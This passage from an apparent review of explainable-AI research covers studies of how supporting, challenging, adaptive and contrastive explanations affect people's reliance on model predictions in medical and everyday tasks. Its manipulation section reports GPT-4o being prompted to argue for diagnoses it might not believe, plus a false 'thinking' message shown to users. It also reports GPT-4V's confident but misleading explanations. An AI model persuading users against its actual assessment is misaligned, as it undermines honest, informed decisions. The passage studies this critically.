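They also suggest that a user can discount evidence she considers irrelevant. Their example is a clinician who ignores dense hair in a photograph of the skin, even though the model gives it a high weight. If the dermatologist likewise ignores the sticker, the other three weights cancel out, and the probability of melanoma returns to 0.60. She has then corrected the classifier's error without anyone pointing it out. She could not have done this with a supporting explanation that left out the sticker and the patch.

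But the evidence still comes from the model that made the error. Suppose the training photographs contained very few melanomas with dark patches, and the classifier had learned that patches are equally common in both classes. The patch would then have a weight of zero, and the lists for "benign" and "melanoma" would both omit it. The filter in the first step could also remove the correct diagnosis. Even when the system withholds its verdict, a user can guess it by seeing which option has the most evidence.

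### Testing the framework on house prices

Le and colleagues tested the approach with 302 people recruited online, who judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each participant saw 12 houses, described by six features such as age and quality of construction. The model's predictions were wrong for half of the houses. Its confidence was fairly high for half of its correct predictions and half of its wrong ones, and participants were not told which were which.

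One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The third group could see the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. Participants divided 100 points among the prices to show how likely they thought each was.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
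|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and whether it was right (1) or wrong (0). The group with evidence on every option scored significantly better than both others, and all three groups took about 18 minutes. But none of the groups did well, since a person who put 50% on every answer would have scored 0.25 whatever they chose.

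The fall in overreliance is large, but two of the groups never saw a prediction they could accept or reject. Their figures measure how often they happened to choose the same price as the model. No group worked without AI, so we also don't know how many people would have made the same mistakes unaided.

Whether showing evidence for every option helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with the first group, people who saw evidence for every option agreed with 21 percentage points fewer of the wrong predictions and 7 points fewer of the right ones. The gain outweighs the loss when half the predictions are wrong. If the model were right on 90 of 100 predictions and these differences stayed the same, people would agree with about six fewer right predictions and two fewer wrong ones. The approach would improve accuracy only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time,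 even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right answer. People might behave differently with a more accurate model.

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to explain each choice. For 10 of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence on every option used the model's evidence more often than the other groups. They also noticed when two prices had similarly mixed evidence, and learned from this that the model was uncertain. People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored that evidence, probably because they couldn't tell which price it supported.

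For one house, all the evidence on "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. When a model makes a confident mistake, the evidence on every option points to the wrong answer, so presenting it without a recommendation can mislead users about as much as recommending that answer would.

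### An independent test

Miller was a co-author of that study. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea independently with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read descriptions of four people and estimated the probability that each one earned more than the median income. The descriptions gave 20 characteristics, including age, education and life satisfaction. A bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates was meant to raise the stakes.

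The model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool. Its evidence came from SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method, and appeared as bar charts with written summaries. One group could click two buttons to open the evidence for and against, in line with Miller's idea that users should control what they see.

| Group | Participants | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
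|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence only, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The group that followed Miller's framework most closely had the worst average score, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but it could have missed a small benefit or harm. The results do contradict the expectation that giving evidence on request would clearly produce the best decisions.

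The evidence also seems to have replaced some of the participants' own thinking. When asked how they had decided, 92% of those without AI mentioned at least one of the characteristics, compared with 55% of those who could request evidence. Kornowicz suggests that people in all the AI groups, including those given no recommendation, may have left part of the task to the system.

This was a hard test for the framework. There were only two possible answers, so evidence against a high income was evidence for a low one, and there were no competing hypotheses to explore. The participants were lay people, and the model was not much better than they were. Kornowicz also scored all the estimates together and didn't measure how often people followed the model's errors, which is where Le and colleagues found their largest effect.

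### How much evidence people require

Two groups can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such a difference among 290 people solving word puzzles. In each puzzle, participants judged whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some of them misleading. The AI's outputs, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4, were right 70% of the time.

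One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from the amount of evidence she requires before she says yes. If H is the share of real themes she finds and F the share of absent themes she wrongly reports, then

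sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, someone who finds 50% of the real themes and wrongly reports 10% of the absent ones has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a threshold of 0.64. A threshold of zero means that she misses real themes and reports absent ones at the same rate, and a higher one means that she is slower to say yes.

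Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three kinds of recommendation lowered the threshold compared with having no AI, by 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation. When the AI made no recommendation, the threshold fell by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations make people accept weaker evidence. In a police investigation, for example, that could lead to more false accusations.

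The finding doesn't settle much. The difference between 0.19 and 0.09 is small, and the unaided participants started with a very high threshold of 1.16. Lowering it brought them closer to treating both kinds of mistake equally, which might be an improvement where missing something is the worse mistake, as with melanoma. The paper also claims that experts are just as susceptible, but the people it calls experts were lay people who knew more about such puzzles.

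### Nine infants at a Norwegian clinic

Miller intended his framework for experts with serious decisions to make, and none of these experiments involved such experts. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following the developers of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants. To protect the infants, the team showed the clinicians the estimate only after they had decided on further treatment.

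When the model gave a risk of 1% for an infant who had slightly worried the clinicians, one of them asked to see what the model had seen in the video. The developers had expected questions about how the model worked. They then noticed that the clinicians settled disagreements by replaying a few seconds of video until they saw the same thing, so the developers added a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch. When the graph rose at the end of another infant's video, the clinicians watched that part again and found a clenched fist, which they judged harmless without other signs.

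For the eighth infant, the model estimated a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician's first reaction was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely. Clinicians usually can't make a confident diagnosis before the age of one or two, so they couldn't tell from the disagreement whether the model was wrong.

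Sporsem and colleagues interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI because it let clinicians test the model's output against their own judgment. But the system always showed its overall estimate, so the study did not test the effect of withholding it. The study does suggest that experts will examine evidence when it points to something they can check. Sporsem and colleagues also warn that clinicians who find a clenched fist where the graph rises may assume that the model detected the fist too. They could then trust the model too much, or blame themselves whenever its output differs from their judgment.

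### Arguments for two diagnoses

A research group at the University of Milano-Bicocca makes a related proposal. It calls the usual design "oracular" and its own alternatives "frictional AI", meaning systems that deliberately make users stop and think. Fregosi's *How to Explain in XAI?* describes one of these, the "judicial" protocol. The system presents two diagnoses with a persuasive argument for each, and the clinician decides between them like a judge.

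Miller's evaluative AI would give evidence for and against each option, but the judicial protocol gives only the case for each, and its arguments don't have to be factual. Two biased arguments are meant to make the clinician think harder than one would. But at least one of them must support a wrong diagnosis, and she has no balanced account to check it against.

The group tried the protocol with eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists, who looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. They first diagnosed each X-ray unaided, then saw two maps of it, one showing evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against, and could change their diagnosis. Overall accuracy was no worse with the maps, and it rose among the experienced clinicians (p = 0.045). The less experienced clinicians became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

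This result shows that two opposing arguments don't necessarily confuse clinicians, but not that they work better than a recommendation, because nobody received one. The study also had no group that looked at the X-rays a second time without the maps, so some of the improvement may come from the second look.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe a study that makes the missing comparison. Clinicians and medical students diagnose five written cases with a single recommendation, then five with two competing diagnoses. For some participants, one system presents the case for both diagnoses, while for others two systems each support one. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the design. They acknowledge that the fixed order is a weakness, since people may improve with practice. The competing diagnoses also always include the correct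 one, which a real system can't guarantee.

Fregosi predicts that the single recommendation will produce more accurate diagnoses because it is less ambiguous. He expects the competing arguments to give clinicians a stronger sense that the decision is theirs, and perhaps more confidence in it. If this is right, the case for the judicial protocol will have to rest on responsibility and on maintaining clinicians' skills, because more confidence in less accurate diagnoses would not benefit patients.

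### Effort, lost verdicts and one-sided searching

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that examining several options takes more work than reading one answer. But he argues that people will engage more with a process that matches how they already think and leaves them in control.

The experiments only partly support this reply. The extra effort was modest. In the word puzzles, people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle without a recommendation and 28.9 with a bare one, and there was no difference in time on house prices. When Kornowicz let people choose whether to see the evidence, only 57 of 91 opened both sides every time, so control alone did not ensure engagement. The Norwegian clinicians were much more willing to look, but they were accountable for the children and had a research team beside them.

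A harder objection is that withholding the verdict discards useful information. If a model is right 95% of the time and a user is right 80% of the time, the model's verdict is useful to her, and she may not be able to work it out from a list of features. One reply is that a verdict discourages her from using knowledge the model lacks. This is reasonable when she has a lot of such knowledge. When she has little, the figures from the house-price experiment suggest that withholding the verdict would prevent more right answers than wrong ones.

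A compromise is to rank the options. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose representing evidence and hypotheses as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. Each argument and link has a weight between 0 and 1, and a formula combines these weights into a final strength for each hypothesis. In their simplified example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which in turn support or attack treatments. The final strength is 0.40 for both antiviral drugs and antibiotics, and 0.31 for a bronchodilator, which opens the airways.

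The network can represent evidence about other evidence, which a simple sum of weights cannot do. For example, a dermatologist could add an argument that stickers have nothing to do with moles, and the ranking would change. Yin and colleagues say that the ranking expresses the system's preferences and is not a final decision. But users may well treat the top option as a recommendation, and Miller warned in an earlier paper that showing probabilities could make people fixate on the most likely option. Yin and colleagues haven't tested the proposal on users, and they don't know whether existing formulas keep the ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly.

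Another risk is that a user who chooses which hypothesis to examine will look only for evidence that confirms what she already believes. A dermatologist who is sure that a mole is benign may never open the evidence for melanoma. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who opened one side of the evidence usually opened the other within a few seconds, so they don't seem to have been looking only for confirmation. But unlike the dermatologist, they had no prior diagnosis to defend.

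Miller's design offers some protection, because it shows the evidence for and against each option together. With two classes, the dermatologist would see the dark patch even if she opened only "benign", but with seven she might see that the patch counts against her diagnosis without learning which disease would explain it better. Miller also suggests, as future research, a system that gives no advice until the user has chosen an answer, and then intervenes only if it disagrees by more than some threshold. This could alert a user who has searched on only one side. However, the system would again be recommending an answer, which could be wrong, and someone would have to set the threshold.

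## The view that support or challenge should depend on confidence or trust

Several policies are conditional, including Miller's idea of a system that intervenes only when its disagreement with the user is large enough. Under such a policy, the system presents the case for some predictions and against others. Ideally, it would present the case against a prediction mostly when the prediction is wrong, so it needs some sign of when that is likely.

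### Acting on a sign of error

A classifier that could reliably detect its own errors wouldn't need to explain them. With two classes it could switch its answer, and with more it could at least pass the case to a person. A policy of supporting some predictions and challenging others is therefore useful only when it relies on imperfect signs of error, such as a low confidence score or a disagreement between two models.

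In a two-class task, if predictions were wrong more than half the time when the sign is present, the system should switch its answer. So if it uses the sign well, the predictions it challenges will still be right more often than wrong. This doesn't have to hold with more classes. If a classifier scores three diagnoses 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the first is its best guess but is probably wrong.

Whether a challenge helps also depends on how users react. Suppose it lowers their acceptance of wrong predictions by b and of right predictions by a. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, then in a two-class task the challenge improves decisions when

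p · b > (1 − p) · a

The model's confidence is informative about p. The user's trust may not be, but it can affect a and b.

A good sign may also work better if the system acts on it directly instead of leaving the choice to the user. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people visual puzzles along with a model's answer and its probability for every option. People solved 60.5% of the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the system had accepted the model's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the model's errors than people did (31.2% against 37.5%), so the gain came from accepting right answers that people had rejected. The calculation was made afterwards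 from the same answers, and in medicine a person may have to decide every case anyway. Still, a designer with a good sign should check whether explanations add anything beyond acting on the sign directly.

### One side when confident, both sides when unsure

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people counter-evidence only for predictions with confidence below 70%. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned the same idea into a policy called adaptive explanation and tested whether it improved decisions.

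Bansal and colleagues wanted a harder test than earlier studies had used. In those studies, explanations made people more accurate, but the model alone was more accurate still. On fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model was right 87.0% of the time. Under those conditions, an explanation could raise people's accuracy merely by persuading them to agree with the model. The researchers therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, and looked for complementary performance, meaning that a person and a model together do better than either does alone.

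They recruited 1,626 people online and had about 100 in each condition after screening. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, a second did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third answered 20 four-option questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The model classified 84% of the reviews in each set correctly. It got 65% of the LSAT questions right, compared with 67% for people in a pilot study. Participants learned the correct answer after each question and earned bonuses for accuracy.

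One condition on each task had no help from the model. In all the others, people saw the model's answer and its confidence, with one of these additions:

- no explanation
- reasons for the predicted class
- reasons for the predicted class and the runner-up
- an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the predicted class alone if confidence was above a threshold, and for both classes if it was below

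LIME chose the highlighted phrases in the reviews. One of the researchers picked the phrases for another adaptive group, to test whether better explanations would help. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote all the arguments because no program at the time could produce reasonable ones.

Every group that had help from the model achieved complementary performance. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw reasons for the predicted class. But no explanation did significantly better than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks. Neither did the adaptive policy, even when a person picked the phrases.

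On the beer reviews and the LSAT, seeing reasons for the predicted class led people to accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. This made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, people who saw these reasons caught somewhat more errors than those who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could spot those errors by themselves.

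The adaptive policy also had some of its intended effect. When the model's confidence was low, people agreed with it less often than if they had seen only reasons for its answer, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. Bansal and colleagues point out that people still had to find the model's confident errors. When they rejected an uncertain answer, they also had to work out the right one, which is hard on an LSAT question.

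Another reason to expect little from this policy is that participants could already see the confidence score that determined which explanation they got. Some had even set their own thresholds, and one accepted any answer with confidence above 85%. For someone who reads the score, switching from a one-sided to a two-sided explanation adds no new information about whether the answer is wrong, so only the highlighted words could add any.

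The threshold for each set of reviews was the model's median confidence, about 89%. Both sets happened to divide the same way.

| Model's confidence | Model right | Model wrong | Explanation under the adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 24 reviews | 1 review | Reasons for the predicted class |
| Below the threshold | 18 reviews | 7 reviews | Reasons for both classes |

Low confidence was a good sign of error here, since 28% of the answers below the threshold were wrong, compared with 4% of those above it. Even so, most of the challenged answers were right. By the inequality above, a challenge below the threshold helps only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than 2.6 times as much as acceptance of right ones. Above the threshold, the reduction for wrong answers would have to be more than 24 times as large. This is a fairly strong argument for leaving confident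 answers unchallenged, even though one of them was wrong.

More recent evidence shows that explanations can do better than confidence scores on some tasks. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, selected so that 60% were right. One group saw the arguments written by Bansal and colleagues, and another saw ChatGPT-5's explanations of its own answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
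|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and a person's argument for it | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's own argument for it | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's arguments always supported its answer, whatever its confidence, yet people who read them corrected the most errors, perhaps because a logical argument in words lets readers find the step that fails. On the visual puzzles, people who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences were not significant. These results need repeating because each group had only 20 people, but they suggest that the choice between a score and an explanation depends on whether users can check the argument.

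### Calibration and confident errors

A rule based on confidence needs scores that mean what they appear to mean. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence c, the share that are right is also c:

P(right | confidence = c) = c

Neural networks often fail this test. RoBERTa, the language model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews, gave poorly calibrated scores, so they corrected the scores with isotonic regression. This method uses labeled examples that the model wasn't trained on to fit a step function from the model's scores to how often it was right. The function never falls as the score rises. If the model was right on 93% of the reviews it scored at 0.99, for example, the method would replace 0.99 with 0.93.

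Because the function never decreases, the correction leaves the answers in much the same order and would hardly change which half is below the median. Calibration matters more when the designer sets a fixed threshold, such as 90%, or when users read the number and act on it.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with a computer, states that appropriate reliance requires well-calibrated confidence. To help people identify wrong answers, the confidence scores must also be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A classifier that classifies 84% of reviews correctly and reports 84% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers are wrong.

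Even a calibrated model makes confident errors, though we can estimate how many to expect. If a calibrated classifier scores 1,000 moles at 0.95 benign, about 50 of them will be melanomas. Under the adaptive policy, the dermatologist would get a high score and a one-sided argument for each of those 50, just as she would for the other 950. The mole in the earlier example, at 0.62, would fall below the threshold, so she would also see the dark patch. The policy gives the least protection against the errors the model makes most confidently. With a higher threshold, the system would challenge more of these errors, but also more correct answers.

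The scores may also be unreliable in the cases where they matter most. If the training photographs included no melanomas of some rare type, the classifier may misclassify all of them with high confidence, and a calibration check on photographs similar to the training set wouldn't reveal the problem. Reliable uncertainty is also harder to compute for language models than for older predictive models, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*.

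Even when low confidence correctly points to an error, the same explanation may affect people differently. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed data from 242 people who judged loan or job applications with a model's help. Some saw feature attributions for each application, and others saw rules or summaries of how the model worked. They looked at 133 decisions in which the model was wrong and unsure. Among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, those who saw attributions copied the wrong answer less often than those who saw rules or summaries (11% against 28%). Among people who do enjoy it, those who saw attributions copied the wrong answer more often (24% against 17%).

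The evidence for this reversal is weak (p = 0.041). The paper's regression table also implies much higher rates of copying for the job applications, so the percentages may describe only the loans. But if the reversal is real, a designer can't rely on the model's confidence alone to choose a good explanation.

Bansal and colleagues themselves suggest looking beyond confidence, because it can't identify errors a model makes with high confidence. A system could instead adapt to how often the user agrees with it, and sometimes play devil's advocate by giving reasons to doubt an answer they agree on.

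### When users trust the model too much or too little

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) developed a policy that gives supporting explanations to users who trust the model too little and challenging ones to users who trust it too much.

In their experiments, each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the model's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the model from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. In most of the experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason simulated the model so that they could control how often it was right. Its confidence was calibrated in some conditions and too high in others.

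They first measured how trust affected decisions without any explanations, counting only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the model's. Doctors accepted 26% of the model's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested a supporting explanation for users whose trust was below 5 and a challenging one for users whose trust was above 8. GPT-4o wrote both explanations. In one example, the model correctly diagnosed laryngitis, and the challenging explanation kept that diagnosis but added that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis.

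Supporting explanations led people to reject fewer right answers when trust was low, and challenging explanations led them to accept fewer wrong ones when trust was high. Both made final decisions more accurate, and using the two together worked better than using either alone.

Always showing the same kind of explanation was less effective. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and constant challenges to an overconfident model left high-trust users worse off than no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason think people may stop examining challenges that appear every time.

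They also tried the policy with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group.

| | No explanations | Explanations chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decisions that were right when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Here the challenges came from the model's own reasoning. The model answered each question ten times, and the system reported the most common answer, with its share of the ten as the confidence. If the user's trust was high, the system showed the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts gave the same wrong answer, the system had no opposing reasoning to show, so even a user who trusted the model completely got no challenge.

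These results should be treated with caution. Srinivasan and Thomason calculated accuracy only for problems on which the user and the model had at first disagreed, so the figures exclude any case where a challenge led a user to abandon a right answer that the model had also given. Each group had just 20 doctors, who made only some of their decisions at high or low trust. Forcing people to pause for ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, so part of the benefit of a challenge may come from slowing people down.

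*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) rejects the more basic assumption that explanations can calibrate users' trust. It cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence without judging their content. If people had done only that in the trust experiments, supporting explanations at low trust should have increased acceptance of wrong answers about as much as right ones. But the sum of the two error rates (right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted) fell in every setting. However, that sum weights both rates equally, even though a missed melanoma is worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

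A more serious limitation for real use is that high trust isn't evidence that the next prediction is wrong. In the simulation, each answer was right or wrong by chance, regardless of the user's trust. High trust is harmful only if it exceeds what the model's accuracy justifies, and Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that it may be fine when the model is much more accurate than the user. A fixed threshold of 8 doesn't distinguish between a dermatologist who trusts the classifier too much and one who has correctly noticed that it is excellent.

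A system would also need to find out how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to estimate trust from earlier answers, but all were poor at detecting high or low trust. Asking people for a rating didn't seem to change how they behaved, so a system could ask for one. But the participants based their ratings on immediate feedback. A dermatologist may wait days for a biopsy result, and if she leaves a mole alone, she may never learn whether she was right.

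### A contrast with the user's likely mistake

Trust is a user's general attitude to the model. A system could also try to predict the user's answer in a particular case. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that compares its own answer with the one most people would probably give.

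The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for an invented person. The assistant produced its explanations in four steps:

1. A model recommended an exercise. Buçinca and colleagues simulated its mistakes so that it was right 71.4% of the time.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of lay people, predicted which other exercise people would be most likely to choose.
3. The system compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's choices. For each feature, it subtracted the weighted score of the likely human choice from that of the recommendation. A positive result favoured the recommendation.
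4. GPT-4 turned the differences into a short text.

In one example, a 62-year-old named Natalie wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The assistant told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her, but it suggested Pilates. It said that resistance training might build more muscle but that Pilates would do more for her flexibility.

The experiment included 628 people. They answered five questions without help, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone to measure how much they had learned. One group saw ordinary explanations that supported the recommendation without a comparison.

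| | No AI | Supporting explanation | Contrast with a predicted human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy afterwards, without help | 32% | 39% | 47% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | – | 58% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from the contrasts than from ordinary supporting explanations. While they had help, both groups were about equally accurate (56% with contrasts and 58% with ordinary explanations). Contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise led to less learning (41%) than contrasts with the predicted one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Some people may need a different contrast, because the second model predicted what an average person would choose, and people's choices varied a lot.

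The contrasts did not reduce overreliance, and the study's design made it hard for them to. When the recommended exercise was wrong, the exercise it was compared with was also wrong, and usually worse, so someone who chose the alternative would still have made a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues say that future work should test contrasts in which the alternative is better.

Such a test might turn out badly, because these contrasts challenge the user's likely answer and support the model's. Suppose the dermatologist leans towards melanoma and the classifier wrongly predicts "benign". The contrast would then explain why "benign" is the better diagnosis, giving her reasons to abandon a correct answer. Buçinca and colleagues also tried showing contrasts after people had chosen an answer. Making people answer first had reduced overreliance in earlier studies, but it didn't in this one. The researchers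 suggest that criticism of a person's own choice may have been especially persuasive.

They conclude that contrasts are useful in some situations, such as when the model is confident. That would suit training, where the aim is to teach people something the model gets right. For catching errors, a model of human answers might be more useful as a check on the classifier. If it had learned from good dermatologists and predicted "melanoma" where the classifier predicted "benign", the disagreement would be a reason to look again.

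### Whether adapting to trust is manipulation

A system that adapts to a user's trust chooses which reasons to show based on their expected effect on that user. Two dermatologists could photograph the same mole and receive opposite arguments because only one of them is sceptical of the system, and neither would know what the other had seen. A company could use the same estimate of trust to find out when its customers are most easily persuaded.

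Two details of the experiments illustrate this worry. Srinivasan and Thomason instructed GPT-4o to write a convincing case for a diagnosis "even if you don't believe" it was correct. In another condition, they showed low-trust users a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. This false message was meant to raise users' opinion of the advice, but it didn't improve their decisions.

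Low trust can also be justified. In one setting, the simulated model was right 64% of the time but displayed confidence that should have averaged about 72%. People working alone answered the same kind of question correctly 67% of the time. Many had good reason to be sceptical, and the policy responded by giving them more arguments for the model's answers. They made better decisions with those arguments, but a system that treats every loss of trust as a bias to correct will sometimes lead people to abandon a sound judgment.

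Srinivasan and Thomason defend the policy by saying that it should detect when trust gets in the way of careful thinking, and that it isn't meant to force or manipulate anyone. They reject misrepresenting what the AI believes, and they encourage designers to tell users that the system is modelling their trust. Arguably, no policy is neutral, since a designer who knows that trusting users accept more errors, and still gives everyone the same supporting explanation, is also choosing how to affect those users.

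Both sides can be right about different versions of the policy. Drawing a trusting dermatologist's attention to a real dark patch isn't manipulative, provided she knows that the system adapts to her and can see the evidence it would show a sceptical colleague. A forced pause easily meets these conditions, but the false message about thinking does not, because it depends on the user not knowing what is going on. A challenging explanation can meet them too, but a user who knows it appeared because of her trust rating might take it less seriously. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test whether the policy still works once people know about it.

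## Do supporting explanations lead people to accept wrong predictions?

The case for challenging predictions, whether always or only for users who are too trusting, depends partly on the claim that people accept a wrong answer more often when they read reasons for it. In the experiments described so far, supporting explanations made people accept more errors on two of Bansal and colleagues' three tasks, but apparently not on Reingold and colleagues' hotel reviews.

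A good test of whether supporting explanations lead people to accept wrong predictions has to analyze wrong predictions separately from correct ones. It also has to compare how people respond to a prediction with an explanation and to the prediction alone, because a wrong prediction can mislead people even without an explanation.

### Melanomas, moles and two groups of readers

An experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* meets both conditions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in skin photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026).

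Each person judged 12 photographs, once with a classifier's help and once without. The researchers picked the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two, close to its real accuracy. One group saw only the predicted class and the model's confidence. The other groups saw one of three supporting explanations: a Grad-CAM map, a set of similar photographs with the same label as the prediction, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

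| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right (points) | Change in accuracy when the model was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who gave up the right one accepted the wrong one, so the last column also shows how much acceptance of errors rose. Among people who saw only the prediction, the rise was about two thirds as large as among people who also read a written explanation. The explanation accounts for the remaining 6.5 points, or roughly one extra mistake for every 15 wrong predictions. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate the extra harm at 4.8 points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 9.3. The effect is probably real,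 but it could be very small.

The written explanations were also the most helpful when the model was right. If the differences in the table held for other classifiers, written explanations would give better average accuracy than bare predictions whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. This classifier was right 83% of the time, and people improved by 7.7 points overall with written explanations, compared with 4.8 with bare predictions. That is a fair argument for supporting explanations, although average accuracy doesn't reflect the greater harm of missing a melanoma.

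GPT-4V's explanations usually went wrong by citing medical criteria that the mole met only partly or unclearly, and rarely by inventing something. For example, when the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, so this sounds like something a doctor would say.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the model was right, lay people did better with written explanations than with maps or similar photographs, and the gap was more noticeable when the explanations were poor. Zewe adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the model was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between how confident people felt and how often they were right, so their doubts were a less useful warning. Xu and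 colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

In a second experiment with a harder task, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of many different skin diseases and typed in up to three diagnoses. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The classifier, which was right about 79% of the time, raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Its wrong predictions had no detectable effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Accuracy rose most when physicians saw the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least when they saw written explanations (17.7 points), although that difference could be due to chance.

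These figures can't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians resist wrong advice. The physicians were wrong almost nine times in ten without help, and a physician who would have misdiagnosed a photograph anyway loses no accuracy by copying the classifier's mistake. The results would look much the same if many of them had abandoned their own wrong diagnosis and adopted the classifier's.

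### More agreement without better decisions

Written explanations raised agreement in other experiments too. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether the explanation's persuasiveness matters. The 320 participants read short descriptions of people and judged either whether an adult earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Everyone learned the correct answer after each case.

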